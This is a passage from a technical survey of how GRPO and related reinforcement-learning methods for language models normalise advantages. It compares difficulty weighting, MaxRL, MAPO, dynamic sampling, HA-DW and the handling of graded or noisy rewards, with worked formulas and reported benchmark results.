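Small groups weaken this reweighting considerably. Davis and Recht prove that for any fixed group size, the expected update is $\nabla p$ times a weight that depends only on the solve rate $p$. With eight responses, their formula gives a weight of 1.86 at a solve rate of 50% and 2.47 at 5%. A gain in solve rate at 5% therefore counts 1.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the large-group limit. One reason is that a group of eight with both right and wrong answers never has a standard deviation below 0.33, so the division never multiplies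 a centred reward by more than about 3.

### The charge of difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues named this unequal weighting *question-level difficulty bias* when they proposed Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. Normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, and they did not object to it in general. Other algorithms usually compute one standard deviation for the whole batch, so every question has the same divisor. GRPO computes one per question, and the smallest divisors go to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

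As with response length, they measure the bias against the gradient of the expected reward, which here is the average solve rate. This standard is reasonable because most benchmarks report average accuracy, which rises by the same amount whether the solve rate on one question goes from 5% to 6% or from 50% to 51%.

Davis and Recht are less concerned about the departure, although they see no reason to prefer any rescaling over the plain solve rate. A policy that always answers every question correctly maximises all these objectives, and for a single question the objectives all rank policies identically. Davis and Recht compare the dispute to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better choice depends on the task. The shared optimum is reassuring, but training runs stop before the policy reaches it. Until then, the weights affect which questions improve first,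 and a policy of limited capacity may never reach the optimum.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, use "difficulty bias" for nearly the opposite complaint, that the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives too little weight to hard and easy questions. They argue that training should learn from the rare successes on a question the policy gets right one time in ten, and that a question it gets right nine times in ten still has errors to remove. The complaints differ because Liu and colleagues look at the weight on a gain in solve rate, which is smallest for medium questions. Li and colleagues look at the factor on the difference between the mean scores, and that factor is largest for medium questions.

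By Li and colleagues' measure, Dr. GRPO should be worse than GRPO because its factor is $p(1-p)$, but they say it reduces the imbalance. The imbalance depends on how the factors for different questions compare with one another. A question with a solve rate of 10% has 60% of a medium question's factor under GRPO and only 36% under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's curve still looks flatter on a plot because all its values are smaller.

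They tested their complaint by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the factor. The share of questions that the model always solved rose faster than with GRPO, and the share that it never solved was lower. Removing the factor amounts to dividing the centred rewards by their variance instead of their standard deviation, which Davis and Recht show is close to gradient ascent on the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The experiment therefore supports giving very easy and very hard prompts more weight than GRPO does.

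*Harder Is Better* (2026) divides by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean, so that the sizes of the advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group. For rewards of 0 and 1, the mean absolute deviation is $2\mu(1-\mu)$, or twice the variance, so the update is the same as the one Li and colleagues tested, up to a factor of two.

### Extra pressure on hard questions

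The usual reply to the charge of bias is that hard questions deserve the extra weight. The policy has the most to gain on them, and it may never learn them if it trains mostly on questions it already answers correctly some of the time. Bay and Yearick treat the division as a choice that can help with hard questions, though training then no longer follows raw accuracy. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division separately, as a way of adapting the step size to each question.

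GRPO's weight is symmetric, so a question with a 95% solve rate gets the same weight as one with a 5% solve rate. The reply's argument about hard questions cannot justify giving easy questions that much weight.

Multiplying GRPO's advantages by the fraction of wrong responses, $1-\mu$, keeps the extra weight on hard questions but removes it from easy ones. The weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.4 at a solve rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. This is F-GRPO's focal weight with $\gamma = 1$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the rule performs gradient ascent on $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. They interpret the second term, which is largest at a solve rate of 50%, as a regulariser that discourages the policy from fitting the training questions too closely. The Chinese company Moonshot AI achieved a similar effect in its reasoning model Kimi 1.5 by sampling questions in proportion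 to their failure rate.

The best weighting may also change during a run. In controlled experiments, Yu and colleagues found that easier questions brought larger gains early in training, while harder ones became more useful once progress had levelled off. If that holds generally, neither GRPO's fixed weighting nor Dr. GRPO's is best throughout a run.

### How much weight moves on real questions

The practical effect depends on how many problems have solve rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick estimated it with Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Each problem comes with the solve rate of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

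They added up the factors $p(1-p)$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the whole collection and calculated the share that belongs to each range of difficulty:

| Solve rate | Share with centring | Share with standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The division nearly doubles the share of the extreme problems, but these figures are for very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight and the same starting solve rates, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, partly because all eight responses to an extreme problem often receive the same reward, and such groups contribute nothing. The calculation also assumes that the difference between the mean scores is equally large for every problem, which may not be true of a real language model. It measures how the division redistributes weight, not the actual gradients of a training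 run.

The simulation had 6,000 artificial questions and ran for 150 steps. By the end, the average solve rate on the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with centring alone.

Bay and Yearick simulated each question as a single number that set its own solve rate, so learning one question could neither help nor harm another. In a language model, all the questions share the same parameters, and giving hard questions more weight may make the model worse at the rest. The simulation leaves out that trade-off, which is the main reason to care about the weights. It also doesn't separate the effect of weighting from that of step size. Dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every update, so unless Bay and Yearick lowered GRPO's learning rate, it would have learned faster even with equal weights. The result does confirm the arithmetic, since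 the updates on hard questions shrink less under GRPO.

### Dividing by the group's mean: MaxRL

MaxRL, short for Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning, favours hard questions without favouring easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, replace the standard deviation with the group's mean reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\mu}$$

Every wrong response then has an advantage of −1, and every correct one has $(1-\mu)/\mu$, the number of wrong responses per correct one. In a group of eight, a correct response has an advantage of 7 if it is the only correct one and 0.14 if seven are correct. If no response is correct, the advantages are all zero. The group's update is $(1-\mu)(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, so the factor $1-\mu$ grows as the question gets harder, as long as at least one response is correct.

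In very large groups, the weight on a gain in solve rate becomes $1/p$, and the objective becomes $\log p$. Tajwar and colleagues chose this target because ordinary supervised training maximises the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. A trainer normally can't do this for a reasoning model, since the probability of the answer depends on all the possible workings that lead to it. Their starting point is the series

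$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Climbing $\log p$ therefore means improving pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL with a group of $G$ keeps the first $G-1$ terms, and the weight on a gain in solve rate is

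$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

Larger groups therefore change the objective MaxRL optimises, as well as making the update less noisy. In groups of eight, a gain at a solve rate of 5% counts three times as much as one at 50%. The ratio rises to 5.4 with 16 responses and 9.6 with 64, and approaches 10 as groups grow. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same truncated objective and notes that MaxRL approaches $\log p$ only as groups grow. *RL2ML* (2026) extends MaxRL and still has a separate exact objective for each group size. GRPO also has an exact objective for each group size, but it approaches the arcsine rather than the logarithm as groups grow.

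Davis and Recht object that $\log p$ can be interpreted as a "maximum likelihood" objective only when a question has a single correct answer. That interpretation suits a mathematics problem with one final answer, if the workings don't count as part of the answer, but not a programming task where many different programs pass the tests.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed the exact method, while ordinary reinforcement learning hardly improved from its low starting accuracy. They then trained a small model of about 3 million parameters on a million mazes to find paths through them. GRPO with 128 responses per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16.

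Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 responses per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's. MaxRL also improved pass@k over both the original and GRPO-trained models in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker to pick out correct responses, sampling from the MaxRL models was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as sampling from the GRPO models. They suspect that GRPO's extra weight on very easy questions contributes to its losses in pass@k, but they have not tested this separately.

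Other teams have seen less benefit. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with four variants of GRPO, including one that divides by the mean and one that doesn't divide at all. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. *ANCORA* (2026), a method in which a model learns to pose its own problems, divides by the mean for theoretical reasons. Its early, uncontrolled comparisons with dividing by the standard deviation showed no large or consistent difference.

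Hou's runs may have been too short to show a benefit. They lasted 80 steps of 32 questions each, less than half a pass through the 6,400 training questions. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO at first and overtook it only after about 30 passes.

MaxRL has a risk when correct answers are easy to guess. A lone correct response in a group of 16 has an advantage of 15 under MaxRL, compared with 3.87 under GRPO, so MaxRL reinforces a lucky guess almost four times as strongly.

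### MAPO's mixed advantage

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPO*, combine the two divisors. Mixed Advantage Policy Optimization (MAPO) computes

$$A_i = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \lambda\,\frac{r_i-\mu}{\mu}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is now the fraction of the group's responses that are fully successful. For an even split, $\lambda$ is 0 and the advantage is GRPO's. As the group approaches all right or all wrong, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the division by the mean takes over.

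The motivation comes from rewards that combine a right-or-wrong answer, worth 0.9, with correct formatting, worth 0.1. In a group with rewards of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, GRPO gives the first response, which has the right answer but a formatting mistake, an advantage of −1.73. In a group with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1, the two responses with wrong answers get only −1. Huang and colleagues call this larger penalty for a smaller mistake *advantage reversion*. They also object to *advantage mirror*, where rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, although every answer in the first group is wrong and every answer in the second is right.

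The mixture fixes the second problem more fully than the first. For the group that failed, $\lambda$ is 1 and the advantages become −1 and 0.33. But the group with one formatting mistake is three-quarters successful, so $\lambda$ is only 0.25 and the response with the mistake still gets −1.32, a larger penalty than the −1 for a wrong answer in the evenly split group.

For rewards of 0 and 1, MAPO gives hard questions larger updates than GRPO does and easy ones smaller updates. At a solve rate of 10%, the update is 2.3 times GRPO's, and at 90% it is 0.57 times. This table compares the rules by the weight they put on a gain in solve rate in very large groups, relative to the same gain at a solve rate of 50%:

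| Divisor | Weight at 5% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (centring) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Variance | 5.3 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Mean (MaxRL) | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixture (MAPO) | 8.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

Huang and colleagues tested MAPO by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images as well as text, on about 2,100 geometry problems from the Geo3K dataset. With 12 responses per problem, MAPO reached 54.4% accuracy on Geo3K, compared with 51.9% for GRPO. With eight responses, the figures were 54.2% and 50.9%. The two methods performed about equally on three other visual mathematics benchmarks, where MAPO's average was 0.3 points higher than GRPO's with 12 responses and 0.1 points lower with eight.

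They also trained the model on EmoSet, a dataset for recognising the emotions that pictures evoke. MAPO reached 77.9% with 12 responses, but the paper gives two scores for GRPO in this setting, 77.2% and 75.5%, so the gain is either 0.7 or 2.4 points.

An ablation on Geo3K makes the case for $\lambda$ less clear. Dividing by the mean alone gave 50.9%, slightly worse than GRPO. Mixing the two advantages at random gave 53.4%, which is 1.5 points of MAPO's 2.5-point improvement. Choosing the mixture by the group's success rate added only one more point.

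## Unanimous groups and errors from small samples

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so a group whose responses all get the same reward contributes nothing to the update. This is true even when all eight responses are wrong, although a trainer could learn something about the question from that result.

### How often every response gets the same reward

Suppose the policy has solve rate $p$ and generates its $G$ responses independently. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$, and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Only one of these can happen, so

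$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses and a solve rate of 50%, this is $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.8%. At a solve rate of 5%, eight correct responses are practically impossible, but eight wrong ones have probability $0.95^8$, about 66%. Larger groups help much more at 5% than at 1%:

| Solve rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
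| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates in Big-Math. They estimate that 44% of groups would be unanimous with eight responses per group, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figure, 43%. They assume that the 11.2% of problems the model never or always solved in 64 attempts would produce unanimous groups at any group size. This claim is too strong, because a problem with a 1% solve rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

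Those estimates are for a model that is not being trained on the problems. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of unanimous groups in each batch during training, called the *Advantage Collapse Rate*, for six Qwen2.5 models. The models were trained on 500 MATH problems of medium difficulty, with eight responses per problem. The average rate ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion). For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all correct.

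In a wider set of 245 training configurations, the rate of unanimous groups over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy on MATH-500. A rate 10 points higher was associated with a final accuracy about 3 points lower. The rate is an easy warning sign to monitor because the trainer already computes the standard deviations. We can't infer from this association how much unanimous groups reduce accuracy, because the configurations also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect accuracy in other ways.

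### Replacing unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025) proposed *dynamic sampling*. The trainer generates a group for each question in a batch, discards the unanimous groups, and draws more questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. It then updates the policy. The DAPO team had noticed that the share of all-correct groups kept growing during training, so each batch contained fewer useful questions and its gradient became smaller and noisier.

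If a fraction $u$ of groups is unanimous, filling a batch takes about $1/(1-u)$ times as many responses. With the 44% estimated for Big-Math, that is 1.8 times as many, which happens to match the overhead He and colleagues measured for DAPO in their own experiments. The overhead can be much higher. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a reasoning model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. Some of the extra samples were in mixed groups that no longer fitted into the batch, so the developers tried saving those groups for the next one.

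*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling does not necessarily slow training, because in many systems most of the time is taken up by waiting for the few longest responses. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, and it raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five. The team added the changes one after another, so the eight-point gain measures the effect of dynamic sampling with the other four changes already in place.

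*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite result. With eight responses per question, dynamic sampling increased the computation time of each step by over 25% and held back accuracy after about step 75. But in the paper's explanation, the filter removes correct responses from within a group, while DAPO discards whole groups, so the paper may have tested a different procedure from DAPO's.

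The average update favours the same questions whether or not unanimous groups are replaced. In plain GRPO, these groups enter the batch average as zeros. Removing them makes the average $1/(1-u)$ times as large but, apart from differences in response length, does not change its direction. Dynamic sampling therefore undoes the dilution that *Selective Rollout* describes, and this correction grows with $u$.

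GRPO and DAPO both bias training towards questions of medium difficulty, because most groups from hard and very easy questions are unanimous. These groups contribute nothing in GRPO, and DAPO discards them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO causes this bias by discarding groups, but DAPO only fails to remove a bias that GRPO already has. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes varying the number of responses per question, so that hard questions get enough attempts to produce a success.

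### Giving unanimous groups a signal

A trainer can also keep these groups and compare their rewards with something other than the group's mean. The simplest choice is a fixed number, which Bay and Yearick mention. With a reference of ½, correct responses always get a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage, even if every response in the group gets the same reward. Subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient.

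Making wrong responses less likely raises the solve rate $p$ on average, because the expected score of a wrong response is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. But the update is noisy, since this signal is small. The expected difference between correct and wrong scores, which can be measured in a mixed group, is $1/p$ times as large in magnitude, or 20 times at a solve rate of 5%.

AVSPO, a method from He et al., adds imaginary rewards instead. It resembles *NGRPO*, but it changes only unanimous groups, and only while the batch contains many of them. It adds more imaginary rewards when a larger share of the batch's groups is unanimous. These rewards count towards the group's mean and standard deviation but don't belong to any response. In a group of eight wrong responses, one imaginary reward above zero gives each response an advantage of −0.35, and six evenly spaced ones give −0.73. In all-correct groups,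 the advantages are the same size but positive.

AVSPO's average over seven benchmarks was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO's for the six models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a separate comparison gave these results:

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0 | 65.3 | 1.0 |
| Unanimous groups dropped, not replaced | 67.1 | 66.2 | 1.0 |
| DAPO | 68.3 | 65.8 | 1.8 |
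| AVSPO | 74.1 | 69.7 | 1.0 |

The baseline is somewhat suspect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 86.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, before training, and every method in the table lowered that score substantially. GRPO lowered the GSM8K score of all six models and AVSPO lowered it for five, so at least some of AVSPO's advantage on GSM8K comes from lowering scores less than GRPO did.

Earlier responses can also provide contrast within a group. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes AR3PO, which generates responses in stages and stops once one is correct. If all are wrong after the last stage, it replaces one with an earlier correct response to the same question. Stopping early saves sampling on easy questions. Reuse can't help with a question the policy has never solved, and the reused response comes from an older version of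 the policy.

### How many responses a question needs

Mixed groups have a problem of their own, because a handful of responses gives only a rough estimate of the solve rate. For right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of a group's update is its standard deviation, and small groups understate this on average. Bay and Yearick calculated how many responses it takes for the average update, with unanimous groups counted as zero, to reach a given share of its value in a very large group:

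| Solve rate | 90% of the full update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The usual eight responses reach 93% of the full update at a solve rate of 50% and only 54% at 5%. For an acceptable shortfall $\varepsilon$, the required group size is roughly

$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

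At a solve rate of 5% and a shortfall of 5%, the approximate formula gives 53 responses, but the exact number is 69. The formula's answer is too low because it does not fully account for unanimous groups.

This rule concerns only the average strength of the update. For any one question, the average direction is the same at every group size. The rule also depends on dividing by the standard deviation. With centring alone, the average update is $(G-1)/G$ of the full one at every difficulty. The figure of 69 therefore gives a trainer who drops the division no reason to use larger groups for hard questions, though other reasons remain, such as less noise. He et al. found that groups of six to eight responses gave the best balance between useful updates and cost.

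### Rare mixed groups on very hard questions

On a very hard question, almost every group contains only wrong answers, so the entire expected update comes from the few mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, work out an extreme case in which the policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and 98.7% of groups of 128 produce no update. About one group in 79 is mixed, so the average update from a mixed group is about 79 times the overall mean. The variance of the update is at least 77.6 times the squared length of its mean.

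Small groups still rarely discard correct responses to hard questions, however, because a correct response is in a unanimous group only if all the others are correct too. The all-wrong groups do waste the computation used to generate them.

The more serious risk is that the successes come from only a few questions. Kim and Barke trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 problems that it solved about 2% of the time, with 16 responses per problem. Ordinary GRPO led for roughly the first 250 updates, then fell behind two versions that also trained on responses written using a partial solution. By the end, it had lowered pass@k below that of the untrained model. They attribute this to GRPO repeatedly reinforcing the few problems where it had succeeded early on.

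Hints produce new correct responses, but they also change the training objective. If a hint makes one correct response ten times as likely, that response counts ten times as much unless the trainer corrects for it. One of the two versions with hints made that correction. Its lead over ordinary GRPO was statistically significant in pass@k but not in pass@1.

### The bias in mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proves that leaving out unanimous groups distorts the advantages in the rest. Take centred advantages with rewards of 0 and 1. If the trainer knew the solve rate, the advantage of response $i$ would be $r_i - p$. GRPO uses the group mean $\mu$ in place of $p$, so every response in the group has the same error, $p - \mu$. Over all groups, $\mu$ averages to $p$ and the error averages to zero. Over mixed groups alone, the average of $\mu$ is

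$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

The expected mean reward of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect responses, is higher than the solve rate $p$ when $p$ is below 50% and lower than $p$ when it is above 50%. Advantages estimated from mixed groups are therefore too low on average for hard questions and too high for easy ones.

Groups of two are enough to see why. At a solve rate of 10%, there are three possibilities:

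| Rewards | Probability | Group mean | Error in both advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.81 | 0 | +0.1 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Both correct | 0.01 | 1 | −0.9 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the errors are 0.081, −0.072 and −0.009, which sum to zero. Only the mixed group in the middle row produces an update. Its correct response gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and its wrong response gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. At a solve rate of 90%, the error in a mixed group is +0.4. A mixed group of eight always underestimates the advantages when the solve rate is below 12.5%, because its mean reward is at least 1/8.

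This is consistent with the proof that leave-one-out baselines are unbiased. That proof averages over every group the policy might produce, while the theorem averages over only some of them, as noted in the paper. The selection also doesn't change the direction of a question's expected update. The excluded groups contribute zero, so omitting them only divides the expected update by the probability of a mixed group.

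The paper's complaint about correct responses to hard questions concerns their average advantage in mixed groups, which with centring alone is

$$\frac{G-1}{G} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}$$

With eight responses per group and a solve rate of 5%, correct responses in mixed groups have an average advantage of 0.83 before division by the standard deviation, compared with a true value of 0.95. The whole shortfall comes from the factor 7/8. A leave-one-out baseline removes that factor and gives almost exactly 0.95, but wrong responses in mixed groups then have an average advantage of −0.17 instead of −0.05.

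*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) uses the same asymmetry to criticise dynamic sampling. As the solve rate approaches zero, filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong responses by an ever larger factor and hardly changes that of correct ones. The paper infers that the policy learns to avoid the wrong responses it has seen without reinforcing the rare correct ones. But filtering doesn't change any advantage within a mixed group, where the positive and negative advantages still sum to zero. The average penalty for wrong responses rises only because filtering removes those with zero advantage from the average.

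Dividing by the standard deviation increases the underestimate of correct responses' advantages. At a solve rate of 5%, a correct response in a mixed group of eight gets an average advantage of 2.35, which is 54% of the 4.36 that the true solve rate would give. The group-size rule gives the same figure because it measures the same shortfall.

These errors are also hard to correct in training because the theorem takes the solve rate as given, while a trainer sees only the group. If all solve rates were equally common in the dataset, questions with one correct response out of eight would have an average solve rate of 20%. The group mean of 12.5% would be too low on average, and the correct response's centred advantage too high.

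The paper's own check supports this. The researchers took 50 MATH questions that each had one correct response out of eight, and sampled 128 more responses to each question. Only 24 of the questions turned out to have a solve rate below 12.5%. Of 50 such questions from DAPO-Math-17k, 15 did.

### Reweighting with HA-DW

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proposes History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW) as a remedy. HA-DW keeps a running estimate of the policy's accuracy over recent batches and compares it with the fraction of correct responses in each group. If the group's fraction is below the estimate by $d$, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct responses by $\lambda e^{d}$ and those of wrong responses by $\lambda e^{-d}$. If the fraction is above the estimate by $d$, HA-DW swaps the two factors. Advantages in unanimous groups remain zero.

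With a running accuracy of 50% and the paper's setting of $\lambda = 1.3$, the advantage of a lone correct response in a group of eight rises from 2.65 to 5.00, while that of each wrong response changes from −0.38 to −0.34. The correct response then has more than twice the combined weight of the seven wrong ones.

The experiments used MATH for training, with eight responses per question. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

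| Model | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, HA-DW | Programming, GRPO | Programming, HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

Over five runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, HA-DW produced small but statistically significant gains on every mathematics benchmark. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW raised the mathematics average only to 47.0%. On MATH-500, the benefit came from the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points. HA-DW leads to longer responses, but it reached 48.0% even when both methods had the same budget of generated tokens.

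It is less clear whether HA-DW works by removing the bias. The constant $\lambda$ scales all advantages alike, so it can't correct an error that differs between hard and easy questions. Yet lowering $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.0 cut the average from 48.7% to 47.4%, a drop equal to more than half of HA-DW's improvement over GRPO. The rest could come from giving more weight to successes on hard questions, which may help even where the group mean is accurate. The extra weight also makes training more dependent on the checker. When the researchers flipped some of the rewards on hard questions, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

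## Graded, combined and noisy rewards

Many tasks have more than two levels of success. A programming checker can return the share of tests that a program passes, a reward model can return any number, and trainers often add small rewards for brevity or correct formatting. With such rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can make trivial differences count as much as large ones. In some experiments, this division also changed what the policy learned to do.

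### The size of a difference disappears

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a group of four responses with rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same advantages as one with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. In both groups, the best response gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give the best response 0.0075 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. If the rewards are shares of tests passed, GRPO reinforces a program that passes 51% of the tests when the others pass 50% as strongly as one that passes every test when the others pass none.

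Right-or-wrong rewards largely hide this problem, because dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the centred rewards by at most about 3 in a group of eight. The multiplier has no such limit with graded rewards: if seven of eight responses get the same reward and the eighth gets 0.01 more, the standard deviation is 0.0033 and the multiplier is 302.

### One vote out of forty

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* examines fractional rewards in a recommender system. A Reddit user asks for film suggestions, several people reply, and a language model learns to write a list of 20 titles. The baseline method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of the people who replied and gives each title that person named a reward of 1. It samples eight lists and standardises the rewards separately at each list position. The choice of person accounts for 85% of the variance of the advantages, so most of the training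 signal depends little on how good the lists are.

Averaging the reward over everyone who replied removes this noise but makes the rewards fractional. Suppose 40 people replied, and only one of the eight lists has a suggested title at a given position. The reward is 1/40 if one person named that title and 1 if all 40 did. The advantage is 2.65 either way, so dividing by the standard deviation can give one person's vote as much weight as all 40. This can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1, because every success earns the same reward.

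With the averaged reward, training of Llama-3.2-3B broke down after about 850 steps, when the policy's divergence from its reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47. But Qwen3.5-2B trained normally once the researchers had added small rewards and a token limit to control the length of the lists. Its results differed by only 0.08 percentage points from those with a 0/1 reward, well within the margin of error. The paper therefore calls the 40-fold amplification a worst case rather than a typical outcome. The two runs used different models and only the Qwen run controlled list length, so they can't show whether the amplification caused the breakdown.

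The 0/1 reward in that comparison comes from the paper's own method, ReMaRk, which gives a title a reward of 1 if anyone named it. This reward ignores the number of votes, so its equal performance suggests that vote counts carried little information in this task. On the main dataset, 88% of the suggested titles came from only one person. After 2,000 steps with Qwen3.5-2B, ReMaRk's lists contained 22.5% of the titles people had suggested, compared with 21.0% for Rank-GRPO. Both methods divide by the standard deviation, so this gain comes from pooling the replies.

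### Noise in groups with little spread

Small differences in reward are often just measurement error. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of agents that act over several turns, derive a bound on how much such error disturbs the update. They treat each observed reward as the response's expected reward plus a random error with variance $\tau^2$. Let $V$ be the total variance of the rewards for a question, including the error. If the trainer divides by $\sqrt{V}$, the mean squared error of the gradient estimated from $G$ responses is at least

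$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the score of a response. With centring alone, the bound is the same except that $V$ is missing. The division therefore raises the minimum noise for questions whose rewards vary little.

The ratio $\tau^2/V$ is the share of the variance that comes from error, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.01 on two questions. The responses to the first also differ in real quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the responses to the second are all equally good. Error then makes up about 0.1% of the variance on the first question and all of it on the second. With centring alone, both questions have the same minimum noise if their scores are of similar size. After dividing by the standard deviation, the minimum is about 900 times as high for the second question as for the first.

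Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the signal from any single question less reliable. It does harm when a batch contains several questions, because a group whose reward differences are entirely noise gets as much total weight as one whose differences are real.

As a remedy, *RAGEN-2* proposes training only on the questions with the largest reward variance. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The best success rate during training rose from 17% without the filter to 38% with it, and only the unfiltered run later collapsed. This supports filtering but does not isolate the effect of the division. The researchers mainly blame the KL and entropy terms in the training objective, which keep their full strength when reward differences are small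 and so dominate the update.

### One outlying reward

A single extreme reward causes the opposite problem, because it inflates the standard deviation and makes real differences between the other responses almost vanish. This can happen when a reward model badly misjudges one response. Here are the advantages in a group of four before and after the best response's reward changes from 0.8 to 10:

| Original reward | Advantage | Changed reward | Advantage |
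|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.2 | −0.63 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 10 | 1.73 |

The gap in advantage between the responses with rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 shrinks from 1.79 to 0.10, and the better of the two now has a negative advantage. Li and colleagues prove the general result in their paper on robust advantages. As one reward grows, its advantage approaches the ceiling of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and every other advantage approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, however good the response.

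A lone correct response among wrong ones produces the same pattern of advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, there is no contrast between the wrong responses to lose, because they all have the same reward.

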